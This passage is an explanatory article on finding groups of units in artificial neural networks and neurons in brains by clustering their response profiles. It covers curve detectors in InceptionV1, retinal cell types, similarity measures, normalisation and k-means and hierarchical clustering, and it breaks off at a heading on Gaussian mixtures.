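# Finding hidden groups of units in neural networks by clustering their responses

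## Units, tuning and what a group label leaves out

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a category or a next word. It consists of layers of small calculations called units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by weights, adds the results, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes on a single number, called its activation for that input. Training sets the weights automatically. Nobody decides in advance what a given unit will respond to, so researchers have to find out by experiment, as a physiologist does with a nerve cell.

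Researchers can run that experiment on a whole layer at once by clustering units by their responses. They feed the network a chosen set of inputs, record every unit's activations, and use an algorithm to group the units that respond similarly. They often start with units that already share a label, such as "face-selective units", to find out whether the label covers one kind of unit or several.

### Activations, profiles and directions

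Clustering starts from a matrix with one row per unit and one column per input. The entry in row *i* and column *k* is the activation *h*ᵢ(*x*ₖ), the response of unit *i* to input *x*ₖ, as in *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022). Each row is a unit's response profile, or tuning, and each column is the state of the whole layer for one input. Physiologists describe real neurons in much the same way. *Learning to cluster neuronal function* (Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2025) treats each neuron as a function that takes in a complicated stimulus and returns one number. A row of the matrix samples a unit's function at a limited number of inputs, so two units with identical rows may still differ on inputs that nobody tried.

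In a language model, a column stands for one position in one text, because the model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a unit has a separate activation at each token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, describes an imaginary neuron for the concept "blue". Its activation is large at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and changing the activation by hand moves the model's output towards or away from blue things. The matrix records only the activations, so finding their effect on the output requires an intervention like this one.

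Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several things with no obvious connection. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites reports of this in both brains and artificial networks. What a layer represents may therefore not correspond to its individual units. Suppose that *f* measures how face-like a picture is and *c* how car-like, and that one unit's activation is *f* + *c* while another's is *f* − *c*. Neither unit tracks faces alone, but half their sum is *f* and half their difference is *c*. A weighted combination of units like these is called a direction. A direction has a value for every input, so it can have a row in the matrix just as a unit does, and researchers can cluster directions too. These include the "features" found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained for that purpose.

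### How one name can cover two groups

Researchers name units in groups because there are far too many to name one by one. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model from Meta, has 32 layers. Each layer contains 14,336 neurons of the kind that Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, so six layers contain 86,016. Researchers can manage this many units by using aggregate labels, which give a whole set one name or one average score.

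A typical label of this sort appears in *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks* (2024), which compares how final-layer units in five image networks respond to 300 pictures of faces and 300 of objects. Between 10 and 20% of the units responded preferentially to faces, 20 to 30% followed the object category, and fewer than 10% did both. "Face unit" is a fair name for units in the first group, but comparing faces with objects doesn't show whether all these units respond to the same faces.

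Suppose 60 units are labeled "face-selective". Thirty of them respond at 1.0 to faces in left profile and 0.2 to faces in right profile, and the other thirty do the reverse. All 60 respond at 0.1 to objects, and the test set has equal numbers of left and right profiles.

| | Left profiles | Right profiles | All faces | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 units | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 30 other units | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
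| Average of all 60 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

All 60 units in the group respond differently depending on the direction of the face, but their average response, in the bottom row, is 0.6 to each profile. None of the units gives that response, and someone who reads only the bottom row will wrongly conclude that the direction of the face makes no difference to the group.

Looking at the units one by one would fix that, provided the inputs are labeled with the right categories. If the experimenter has sorted the pictures only into "faces" and "objects", the left and right columns do not exist, and all 60 units score 0.6 against 0.1, so no algorithm could split them. These categories are too coarse to separate the units, and the experimenter can only fix this by sorting the pictures more finely or adding new ones.

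A group of 60 units that each responded at 0.6 to both profiles would produce the same bottom row. Some cells in the monkey brain do respond equally to a head turned left and the same head turned right, but differently to other views. This pattern is called mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning, and *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* describes it as prevalent in one face-processing area. The standard deviation across units distinguishes the two cases, because it is 0.4 for each profile in the mixed group and zero in the uniform one. However, a large spread doesn't establish that there are two groups, since units scattered evenly between the extremes also have a large spread.

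Nam, Sato and colleagues (2021), in *View-tuned and view-invariant face encoding in IT cortex*, showed three macaques 1,509 images while recording from 190 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. Eighty-eight sites were reliable and face-selective, but the label "face-selective" leaves out differences in tuning among them. The responses of 39 varied significantly with the angle of the face. Some responded most to frontal views, some to right profiles, and some to both profiles. Each site pools the activity of a small column of neighbouring neurons, so there may be further variety within sites. Nam and colleagues only recorded activity and did not silence any site to see what the animal could no longer recognise.

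The label "face-selective" is still true of all 60 imaginary units and all 88 real sites, and for some purposes it is enough. But it doesn't imply that the units are interchangeable.

### Cell types in the retina

Neuroscientists have long sorted neurons by their responses, with the clearest success in the retina. Retinal ganglion cells carry everything the eye sends to the brain. Early physiologists divided them by hand into cells that respond when light comes on, when it goes off, or both. Later work clustered about 450 mouse cells into at least 12 functional types, while anatomists who sorted the cells by shape counted 15 to 20.

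Baden, Berens and colleagues (2016), in *The functional diversity of retinal ganglion cells in the mouse*, did the same with 11,210 cells from 50 retinas. They filled the cells with a dye that indicates calcium levels, and hence activity, and filmed them through a two-photon microscope during four light stimuli: a flicker that swept through frequencies and contrasts, a bright bar moving in eight directions, alternating green and blue light, and a random checkerboard. They reduced each cell's recordings to 40 numbers, 20 from the flicker, 12 from the bar, 6 from the colours and 2 from the checkerboard. Most of these came from sparse principal component analysis, which here summarises a long trace by its behaviour at a few moments.

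Baden and colleagues grouped the cells by fitting a mixture of Gaussians, a model in which each cluster is a bell-shaped cloud of points in the 40-dimensional space. They chose the number of clusters that gave the lowest Bayesian information criterion, −2 log *L* + *M* log *N*, where *L* is the likelihood of the data under the model, *M* the number of parameters and *N* the number of cells. Each extra cluster adds 81 parameters (40 means, 40 variances and a weight), so it lowers the criterion only if it improves the fit enough to offset them. They fitted cells that responded selectively to the direction of motion separately from the rest, and found 24 clusters in the first group and 48 in the second.

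The team used chemical stains, the size of the cell bodies and existing knowledge of retinal cells to rework the algorithm's 72 clusters into the published 46 groups, which included 71% of the recorded cells. Thirty-two groups contained ganglion cells and 14 contained amacrine cells, a different kind of neuron in the same layer.

One way to check whether the 32 groups were real types was to measure how many times each group's cells covered the retina. Cells of a single type tile the retina, so the areas they respond to should together cover it about once, or about twice if neighbours overlap by 30%. The average coverage was 2.0, but one group's was 7.7, far too high for a single type. Its cells respond to light coming on and going off and to motion in a particular direction. Physiologists already knew of four such types, one for each of four directions, and the clustering had put them all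 together. This was apparently because the 12 numbers from the moving bar in each cell's profile described when the cell responded but not which direction it responded to best. The face example has the same problem, with two directions instead of four.

Responses alone were not enough to tell the large "alpha" cells from their smaller counterparts, which respond to light in nearly the same way, so the team separated the two by the size of the cell body. An antibody stain that had played no part in the separation provided another check. It marked the large cells and not the small ones.

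Baden and colleagues estimate that there may be as many as 40 types. *Nitric oxide modulates contrast suppression*, a later study of the same kind of cells, puts the number at more than 40 and uses a classifier trained on the earlier recordings to assign types to newly recorded cells. Clustering that works in the retina may not work elsewhere, and it is still unclear whether the mouse visual cortex has discrete functional types at all. An artificial network also lacks most of the evidence that made the retinal groups believable, because its units have no shape and cannot be stained. But anyone with a copy of the network can delete a group of units and run the network again to see what changes.

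### Why similar responses are not enough

Deletion matters because a response profile describes what drives a unit, but the unit's function also depends on how the rest of the network uses its activation. Two units can respond identically to every input but cancel each other because they feed into the next layer with opposite weights. A unit can also carry information that later layers don't use.

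Lange and colleagues trained small, simple fully connected networks and clustered the units of each hidden layer in two ways, by how they responded to inputs and by how changes in them affected the output or the training loss. Different measures of response usually produced similar clusters, as did different measures of effect, but there was little agreement between the clusters based on responses and those based on effects. The size of the mismatch may well differ in large networks, but the result is reason enough to treat a cluster of units with similar responses as a hypothesis about function.

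Ablation, which neuroscientists call lesioning, tests the hypothesis. The experimenter removes some units from the computation, usually by setting their activations to zero, and measures what the network can no longer do. To ablate a direction, the experimenter re-expresses the layer's activity in axes that include that direction, sets its coordinate to zero, and converts back to the original axes.

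In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) labelled 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B "addition neurons". The label was sound, since zeroing all 28 cut the model's accuracy at addition from 95% to 24%. Within this group, they found clusters that differed in period. A neuron with period 10, for instance, responds alike to sums of 4, 14 and 24. When they zeroed only the two neurons with period 2, which distinguish odd sums from even ones, probability moved from the right answer to neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity. This failure is more specific than the loss of addition and fits the two neurons' response profile.

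An ablation that harms one ability and spares another suggests that the two rely on different units, but the harmed ability may just be more fragile. In the face example, if removing the left-profile units ruins recognition of left profiles and leaves right profiles intact, left profiles may have been harder to begin with, so any damage of that size would have affected them first. That explanation fails if removing the right-profile units has the opposite result, because a difference in fragility can't account for both. This pair of results is a double dissociation, in which removing group A harms function A and spares B, and removing group B does the reverse. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, call it the "gold standard" in neuroscience for showing that two functions rely on separable machinery. They also point out that researchers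 mostly make do with selectivity, which is whether a unit responds more during one function than during another.

A unit can also matter even if ablating it alone has little effect. Shilov and colleagues found six neurons that together make Llama-3.1-8B follow the article "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Removing any one of them did almost no damage, but removing all six substantially changed the predictions.

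### The steps of the method

Studies differ in their details, but the full procedure has five steps, and the 60 face units can serve for all of them.

1. Profile. Choose inputs that vary in the ways that might matter, here the direction of the face, and record every unit's response to each. A distinction that is missing from the inputs cannot appear in the clusters.
2. Similarity. Score how alike each pair of profiles is. Across the profile faces, two units from the same half of the group have a correlation of +1 and two from opposite halves −1. A measure that discards the sign, such as the absolute covariance that Lange and colleagues include among theirs, would rate all 60 as alike on those pictures.
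3. Grouping. Have an algorithm collect the units with similar profiles into clusters. At this stage a cluster is only the output of an algorithm.
4. Statistical test. Many algorithms return clusters from any data, including a shapeless cloud of points. The researcher therefore compares the result with a null model, a description of how the profiles would be distributed if there were no groups. A cluster that passes is a candidate for a real subpopulation, a set of units whose shared profile differs from that of the rest.
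5. Causal test. Ablate each cluster in turn, and ablate random sets of the same size for comparison. The inputs should be ones that played no part in the clustering; Shilov and colleagues searched for groups with ten million prompts and tested them on ten million others. For the face units, the result to look for is a double dissociation between left and right profiles.

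## Measuring what a unit responds to

Researchers build a unit's response profile in four main ways. They vary a stimulus along one parameter and record the response at each value, or they record the unit's responses to a large natural data set. They can also keep only a summary of the inputs that excite the unit most, or fit a model that predicts the unit's responses and use the fitted parameters as the profile.

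### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

A tuning curve shows how a unit's response changes as one parameter varies, such as the angle of a line. Neuroscientists have long used tuning curves. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* applies them to a family of units in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, that respond where a finely detailed area meets a smooth one. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) used tuning curves to study ten units in layer 3b of the same network.

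They first rotated natural images. Each unit's response was bell-shaped, peaking at one best orientation. As one unit's response faded, another's began, so together the ten units cover most of the circle. Photographs aren't labelled with orientation and radius, so they then drew artificial curves and varied both. The drawings closest to a unit's best orientation and curvature produced responses up to 24 standard deviations above its average over ordinary images.

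Drawings can also rule out other descriptions of what a unit responds to. To test whether the units responded to any shape with the right slant, Cammarata and colleagues drew angles too. A unit responded when one side of an angle lined up with its curve, but it responded more strongly as the corner became rounder.

No set of drawings can include every shape, though, and a tuning curve describes a unit only along the parameters that researchers chose to vary. The team also found that barely perceptible changes to a drawing could move a response by several standard deviations. With a coarse set of drawings, two units that behave alike could get different profiles by chance.

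A natural data set shows what a unit does in ordinary use. Cammarata and colleagues examined unit 3b:379, which was active in only 11% of cases across ImageNet, the source of the network's training photographs. Without seeing the activations, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves more than 45 degrees away from the unit's best orientation, and images with no curve. Images that strongly activated the unit nearly always contained a curve.

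But strong responses are so rare that they barely affect a plain count of images. Cammarata and colleagues therefore multiplied each level of activation by its frequency, which gives that level's contribution to the unit's average output. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the output. The team attributed the rest to noise and to faint curves that the labeller had missed, and they did find faint curves in many of the images. Still, 45% is a lot to attribute to noise and missed curves for a unit that is supposed to have one function.

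Features can also occur together by coincidence in natural images. Many of the photographs that activate 3b:379 most strongly are of clocks, so a profile made only from photographs might suggest that the unit detects clocks. To check, the team multiplied the activation of each unit in the previous layer by its weight into 3b:379, and turned the result into a picture of what had driven the response. These pictures showed curves. The drawings, which contain no clocks, also suggest that the unit responds to curves.

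### What the label "curve detector" covers

The ten units in 3b differ in orientation. Cammarata and colleagues gave the same label to units in three other layers, and those units differ in more than orientation.

| Layer, in order | What the "curve detectors" respond to |
|---|---|
| conv2d2 | Some respond to several small curves nested inside each other, others to a line with shorter lines sticking out of it at right angles. Both also respond weakly to the opposite orientation |
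| 3a | Single curves, with some response to the opposite orientation |
| 3b | Single curves, with no response to the opposite orientation |
| 4a | Curves that belong to particular objects |

The units in 4a show why one kind of profile is not enough to tell what a unit responds to. On drawn curves, unit 4a:406 seems to detect upward-facing curves, with a puzzling extra response at two other angles. In photographs, it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle.

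Even in 3b, the ten orientations leave gaps. Double curve detectors, units that respond to curves in two orientations, help fill them. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the early layers and found directions that respond to curves at orientations where no single unit does. One double curve detector decomposed mainly into two single-curve features and a remaining double-curve feature, which shrank as Gorton increased the penalty on active features. Even a complete set of profiles for the units would have missed these extra detectors.

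Cammarata and colleagues told the types apart by how they respond, not by ablation. *Curve Circuits* (2021), a follow-up article, describes an artificial network with weights set by hand. Its curve units responded much like the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. That supports the account of how curve detectors in 3b work, but it doesn't show that the different types do different jobs.

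### Searching for the parameters

Cammarata and colleagues had to guess that orientation and radius mattered. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) tried to find such parameters automatically in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*. They defined a tuning dimension as a stimulus attribute that accounts for much of the variance in a group of units' activations.

They ran a million ImageNet images through the network and recorded the activations of a whole layer at one random position in each. An algorithm then reduced the activations to a few dimensions. Along each dimension they took 32 evenly spaced points, converted each point back into a pattern of activations, and synthesised an image that produces roughly that pattern. A person looked at the row of 32 images and decided what changed along that dimension.

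One test with a known answer used 28 Gabor filters, which respond to patches of parallel stripes that fade out from the centre. Such a patch has the formula exp(−(*x*′² + *y*′²)/2σ²) · cos(2π*x*′/λ + ψ), where *x*′ and *y*′ are the pixel coordinates after a rotation. The filters differed in the rotation angle, the frequency of the stripes (1/λ) and their phase ψ, which sets where the light and dark stripes fall. Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent signals in a mixture, recovered all three properties. Principal component analysis, whose dimensions must be at right angles to each other, missed the rotation angle, and two other algorithms recovered none of the properties.

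Dey and colleagues expected to find seven dimensions in the first two layers of InceptionV1, three for stripes and four for colour contrasts, because earlier researchers had described the units in those layers individually. Independent component analysis found all seven in both layers, while principal component analysis found five in the first and six in the second.

This is encouraging, but the people judging the images knew what they hoped to see, and Dey and colleagues warn of confirmation bias. They had no numerical measure of success and no such list of expected answers for higher layers. A tuning dimension gives an experimenter something worth varying, but it is not a group of units, and the units may be spread evenly along it.

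### Units with several triggers

A less resource-intensive profile summarises the inputs that activate a unit most. Researchers either collect these inputs from a data set or synthesise one by starting from random noise and repeatedly changing the pixels to raise the unit's activation. When synthesising, they look for the image *x* that maximises *f*(*x*) − *R*(*x*), where *f* is the unit's activation and *R* is a penalty for looking unnatural. When Cammarata and colleagues did this for curve detectors, they got curves every time, even when the search also favoured varied images.

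Most units respond to more than one kind of image. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) gives the example of an output unit for "grocery store", which has to respond both to rows of vegetables and to the front of a shop. A single image synthesized to activate the unit tends to mix the two.

They solved this by clustering the inputs to one unit, whereas most work in this field clusters the units themselves. Using a version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, they took the roughly 1,300 training images of a class and described each by the 4,096 activations of a late layer. They reduced each image's activations to 50 numbers and then to two, and split the images into ten clusters. They then averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster and used that average as the starting point for a synthetic image, giving ten pictures per unit instead of one.

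The pictures for "grocery store" included produce of several colours, a scene with a cashier, and the shop seen from its car park. The network's first label for two of these pictures was a fruit ("custard apple" and "fig"), and its second was "grocery store". For each hidden unit, Nguyen and colleagues used the 1,000 images out of 50,000 that activated it most strongly. They found units at every level of the network that responded to several kinds of picture, with more variety at the higher levels. However, they fixed the number of clusters at ten, so the method can't establish how many kinds of picture a unit responds to.

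The label "grocery store" is still correct for all ten pictures. A label like that would not work for a polysemantic unit, such as one that responds strongly to both donuts and carrots in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025). *NeuronScope* (2026) reports that the pieces of text that excite one neuron in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B form several well-separated clusters of meaning.

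*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) describes a way to measure what many neurons respond to. PRISM collects 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, converts each into a vector that represents its meaning, and sorts the vectors into five clusters. A language model then describes each cluster. OpenAI had labelled one neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, "possibly monosemantic", meaning it might respond to only one thing. PRISM's descriptions of that neuron include quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

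The researchers tested each description by generating new text to fit it and comparing the neuron's activations on that text with its activations on control text. The score is the chance that a fitting text activates the neuron more than a control does, so guessing scores 0.5. In GPT-2 XL, the best of a neuron's five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, and all five together averaged 0.65. With descriptions taken from other neurons, the best averaged 0.65 and all five averaged 0.52. So the best description usually captures something the neuron responds to, but many of the others are weak, and a neuron with five descriptions doesn't necessarily respond to five different things.

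All these methods use only a unit's strongest responses. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that in a Llama model, a neuron's activations for different concepts form separate bell-shaped distributions with little overlap. A concept that produces mid-range activations might therefore never appear among the top examples. Gorton guarded against this in the curve study by sampling images from ten equal intervals between zero and a feature's highest activation.

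If a unit has two unrelated triggers, they probably reach it through different units in the previous layer. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) uses this to split a unit. For each of the unit's strongest activations, it multiplies every activation in the previous layer by its weight into the unit to get a list of contributions. It then clusters these lists and replaces the unit with one subunit per cluster, dividing the original weights among them. Since the divided weights add up to the originals, the subunits' activations add up to the original activation, and the network's output doesn't change.

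Sparse autoencoders also separate mixed signals, but they only approximate the layer's activity. An earlier method, PURE, also clustered a unit's inputs by what drove them, but it did not split the unit, so researchers could not directly adjust one trigger without the others. DUNE's subunits let researchers do this, and Bağcı and colleagues used them to steer the output of a model that handles images and text.

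### Parameters fitted by a model

Neuroscientists can only show an animal a limited number of images, so they often fit a model to the responses they have recorded. In the usual design, which Nellen and colleagues also use, one network computes visual features that all the neurons share. The model assigns each neuron a position in the image and a list of weights *z*, and predicts its response as *z*ᵀφ, where φ is the list of features at that position. The weights *z* serve as the neuron's profile. Once the model fits well, researchers can test it on any stimulus.

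Different combinations of features can produce the same responses, so two neurons that behave identically may get different weights. The weights also depend on the random values from which training starts. Nellen and colleagues report that in earlier studies of the mouse visual cortex, models trained from different starting points grouped neurons rather inconsistently.

Researchers studying an artificial network can record its units directly, so they have less need of such a model. But the neuroscientists who use fitted profiles have made the most progress on a problem that affects both fields.

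### The same computation in another place

The ten curve detectors in 3b do the same thing at different orientations. Their raw responses differ, but for many purposes they are one kind of unit. Researchers call differences they want to ignore, such as position and rotation, "nuisance" differences. A convolutional network applies the same weights all over the image, which largely removes nuisance differences in position but not in rotation.

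In *Rotation-Invariant Clustering of Neuronal Responses in Primary Visual Cortex*, Ustyuzhaninov, Cadena and colleagues (2020) accounted for rotation in a model of 6,000 neurons from the mouse's primary visual cortex (V1). Their model computes every feature at several orientations. Suppose there are four orientations, and one neuron's weights for a feature are (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0.1). A second neuron with the same response pattern rotated by two steps has the weights (0, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1). The two lists have a cosine similarity of only 0.02, but shifting the second by two places makes them identical. The method finds the best shift for each neuron before clustering.

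In *Digital twin reveals combinatorial code of non-linear computations*, the same group (Ustyuzhaninov, Burg and colleagues, 2022) later applied this method to about 13,000 neurons from seven mice. They sorted the shifted lists into 50 clusters, but they describe a continuum with about 30 denser regions, not 50 types. All 50 clusters differed from the whole population in at least one tuning property, though slices of a smooth continuum would too. For each cluster they also synthesised one image to excite all its neurons, shifted and rotated to suit each neuron. The neurons responded to it only about 60% as strongly as to their individual best images, so neurons within a cluster still vary a good deal.

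Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, removed the same kind of difference inside InceptionV1. Gorton trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder on layer 3b's activations for 32 versions of each image (16 rotations and their mirror images). Each resulting feature has 32 blocks of numbers, one per version. To compare two features, Gorton rearranged the blocks of one in each of the 32 ways that correspond to rotating or flipping the image, and kept the highest cosine similarity. The features then fell into families much like those researchers had earlier described by hand, with curves of every orientation grouped together. Gorton judged the families by eye and did not ablate them.

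In *Learning and Aligning Single-Neuron Invariance Manifolds in Visual Cortex*, Bashiri, Baroni and colleagues (2025) object that the rotation-invariant method still separates neurons that differ only in the size of the area they respond to. They also object that a distance between two lists of weights is hard to interpret. They instead compare neurons by the stimuli that excite them.

Many neurons respond equally well to a whole set of images, so a single best image doesn't fully describe what they respond to. In V1, for example, a "complex" cell responds equally to stripes at any phase, while a "simple" cell responds to stripes at one phase. Bashiri and colleagues train a small network to generate the full set for one neuron. The network takes pixel coordinates and a number between 0 and 2π, and outputs an image that changes smoothly as the number changes. The training rewards images that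 excite the neuron nearly as much as its best image does, and also rewards differences between images that are far apart in the set.

The next step is to fit this set to a second neuron by moving, rotating, stretching or shearing all the images by the same amount until they excite it as much as possible on average. If they excite it about as strongly as its own best image does, the two neurons probably do the same thing. The result can depend on which neuron the images came from. A simple cell's one image will fully excite a complex cell, but most of a complex cell's images will barely excite the simple cell.

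Bashiri and colleagues first simulated 36 neurons, six copies of each of six types. The copies differed in position, orientation, size and shear, and clustering recovered the six types. In a separate test, they simulated 40 simple cells of two types, in two sizes and two orientations, to compare their method with the earlier ones.

| Method | Differences it ignores | Groups among the 40 cells |
|---|---|---|
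| Ordinary convolutional model | Position | 8 |
| Rotation-invariant model | Position, rotation | 4 |
| Alignment of stimulus sets | Position, rotation, size | 2 |

The first two models had exactly as many features as the researchers expected groups, so the 8 and the 4 were partly built in. But none of the three answers is wrong, because the number of groups depends on which differences the researcher decides to ignore. That decision can erase a real distinction. For example, a comparison that ignores mirror reflection, as Gorton's does, would have merged the left-profile and right-profile halves of the 60 face units into one group.

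For real neurons, the team used the 100 cells that their model predicted best, out of 458 recorded in V1 of two macaques. They found five clusters, choosing the cut-off partly by looking at the images. The two largest were the familiar simple and complex cells. The smaller ones responded to more complicated patterns, including, in one case, checkerboard-like textures.

Each cluster contained neurons from both animals. Groupings from five random starting points had an average adjusted Rand index of 0.75, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Bashiri and colleagues also showed the generated images to a second model with a different architecture. The images excited the same neurons 89% as strongly as images made for that second model. But the team can't rule out artefacts from the recordings, and they say only new experiments on animals could confirm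 the clusters.

The method would be hard to use on a large artificial network, because it compares every neuron with every other. A hundred neurons give 10,000 pairings, while six layers of Llama-3.1-8B would give about 7.4 billion. The method also relies on moving and stretching images, which has no obvious equivalent for text.

### Normalisation and the choice of stimuli

Before comparing profiles, researchers usually rescale them, and this too decides which groups can appear. Take three units and four stimuli.

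| | Stimulus 1 | Stimulus 2 | Stimulus 3 | Stimulus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Unit B | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Unit C | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The raw responses of all three units differ. B responds twice as strongly as A, and C's response never drops to zero. Dividing each row by its length (the square root of the sum of its squares) makes A and B identical but leaves C different. Subtracting each row's average before dividing, as a correlation does, makes all three identical. Researchers have to choose which of these differences to keep for any profile, whether it holds activations, the variance of a unit's response within each task, or scores for the unit's effect on the output.

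Bağcı and colleagues divide each list of contributions by its length because they care about which earlier units drove an activation, not how strongly. But dividing by length can also remove the only difference between groups. Nellen and colleagues tested their clustering method on 2,500 simulated neurons in two groups, with 30 weights per neuron. The weights were all close to 1 in one group and close to 1.5 in the other, so dividing by length would have merged the two groups before clustering began.

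Bashiri and colleagues rescale each response as (α − α₀)/(α_best − α₀), where α is the neuron's response, α₀ its response to a plain grey image and α_best its response to its best image. Each neuron's responses then run from 0 to 1, so neurons that respond strongly can be compared with those that respond weakly. However, any such scale also magnifies the small fluctuations of a unit that hardly responds to anything.

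Rescaling the responses cannot separate two properties that the stimuli did not vary independently. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues measured how much each neuron's response drops when a striped patch grows too large and when its contrast gets too high. The two measures had a correlation of 0.95, probably because enlarging such a patch also widens the range of its pixel values, much as raising the contrast does. The team kept only the size measure, since these stimuli could hardly have distinguished neurons sensitive to size from neurons sensitive to contrast.

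A natural data set can also fail to reveal everything a unit responds to, as Bağcı and colleagues note. A unit that responds to dogs, violins and the sea will seem to respond only to dogs and the sea if none of the images contains a violin.

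## Turning response profiles into groups

Once researchers have a profile for every unit, they must choose how to score the similarity between two units and which algorithm to use to form groups from those scores. Either choice can change the groups, even if the network stays the same.

### Similarity by response and by effect

The simplest scores compare responses. Lange and colleagues use the absolute covariance,

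*S*ᵢⱼ = |Σₖ (*h*ᵢ(*x*ₖ) − *h̄*ᵢ)(*h*ⱼ(*x*ₖ) − *h̄*ⱼ)| / (*K* − 1),

where *K* is the number of inputs and *h̄*ᵢ is unit *i*'s average activation. The score is high if the two activations rise and fall together, or if one rises whenever the other falls, and it grows with the size of the swings. Dividing it by √(*S*ᵢᵢ*S*ⱼⱼ) gives the absolute correlation, which runs from 0 to 1 and ignores the size of the swings.

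Both scores depend on the test images. If two pixels are bright in exactly the same images, a unit that depends on only one of them will correlate perfectly with a unit that depends on only the other. Input gradients distinguish these units. Unit *i*'s input gradient *g*ᵢ is the list of rates at which its activation changes with each pixel, and the score is |Σₖ *g*ᵢ(*x*ₖ) · *g*ⱼ(*x*ₖ)| / *K*. By this measure, two units are similar if the same small changes to an image affect both, and units that depend on no pixels in common score zero.

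Covariance, correlation and input gradients are upstream measures, because they concern what drives a unit. Downstream measures concern how the unit affects the rest of the network. One downstream measure replaces *g*ᵢ in the last formula with the output gradient, which lists the rate at which each network output changes with unit *i*'s activation. Two units are then similar if a small change in either one's activation would shift the outputs in the same way.

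The other downstream measure uses the loss *L*, the error that training tries to reduce. The score is |Σₖ ∂²*L*/∂*h*ᵢ∂*h*ⱼ| / *K*, the absolute value of an average of second derivatives from the Hessian. It measures how much changing one unit alters the other's effect on the loss. If two units must add up to one target *t*, so that *L* = (*t* − *h*₁ − *h*₂)², the score is 2. If each has its own target, so that *L* = (*t*₁ − *h*₁)² + (*t*₂ − *h*₂)², the score is 0.

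An imaginary layer of four units shows how far upstream and downstream measures can diverge.

| Unit | Reads | Feeds |
|---|---|---|
| A | Pixel 1 | Output 1 |
| B | Pixel 1 | Output 2 |
| C | Pixel 2 | Output 1 |
| D | Pixel 2 | Output 2 |

Clustering by input gradients groups A with B and C with D, while clustering by output gradients groups A with C and B with D. Both groupings are correct, though they share no pairs.

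All these formulas take an absolute value, so opposite responses count as alike. For output gradients, a unit that pushes the network towards answering "7" and one that pushes it equally hard away from "7" get the highest possible normalised score. This is reasonable when looking for every unit involved in recognising a 7, but unhelpful when strengthening a whole group at once, because the two effects would cancel.

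### k-means and hierarchical clustering

Common clustering algorithms differ in how they determine the number of groups and whether they allow a unit to belong to more than one.

| Algorithm | What sets the number of groups | Membership |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | The researcher chooses *k* | One group per unit |
| Hierarchical clustering | The height at which the researcher cuts a tree | One group per unit at each height |
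| Gaussian mixture | Usually a statistical criterion | A probability for each group |
| Community detection | A score, often with an adjustable resolution | Usually one group per unit |

In k-means, the researcher picks the number of groups, *k*, and guesses a starting centre for each. The algorithm puts each unit in the group with the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until nothing changes. Suppose six units have one-number profiles of 1, 2, 3, 11, 12 and 13, and the starting centres are 1 and 2. In the first round, only the unit at 1 joins the first group, so the second centre moves to 8.2. The units at 2 and 3 are now closer to the first centre, so they switch groups. The centres settle at 2 and 12, with three units in each group.

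With *k* = 3, the algorithm returns three groups anyway by splitting one of the trios. It can also merge a small group into a large one nearby.

Any method that takes the number of groups as a setting has this problem. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) divides the neurons of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, into 10, 15 or 20 modules. With 10 modules, one is labelled "Algorithmic Programming" and another "Writing". With 20, the programming module splits into several narrower ones, and "Writing" splits into creative, formal and professional writing. The paper treats this as evidence of a natural hierarchy among the neurons. That may be right, but a method that has to produce more groups will split large ones whether or not a hierarchy exists. The modules had sensible names at every setting, so the names don't help in choosing between 10 and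 20.

Hierarchical clustering postpones choosing the number of groups. Each unit starts as its own group, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two closest groups until only one is left, recording the distance at each merger. These mergers form a tree, and cutting it at a chosen distance gives the groups. Under average linkage, the distance between two groups is the average distance between units over all pairs with one unit in each group.

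*Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020) applies this to neurons in language models, with a distance of 1 minus the absolute correlation. Suppose units A to D instead had absolute correlations of 0.9 within the pairs A–B and C–D and 0.1 between the pairs. Each pair would merge at a distance of 0.1, and the two pairs would merge with each other at 0.9. A cut at 0.05 would then give four groups, one at 0.5 would give two, and one at 0.95 would give a single group.

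NeuroX, a software library that implements the method, uses a default cut of 0.5. Its main function uses the absolute correlation because neurons with opposite responses may carry the same knowledge. The library also contains an alternative version that keeps the sign, despite a note that the results should be identical. Two neurons with a correlation of −0.9 are 0.1 apart in the main version and 1.9 apart in the alternative, so switching versions could unexpectedly change the groups.

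### Gaussian mixtures

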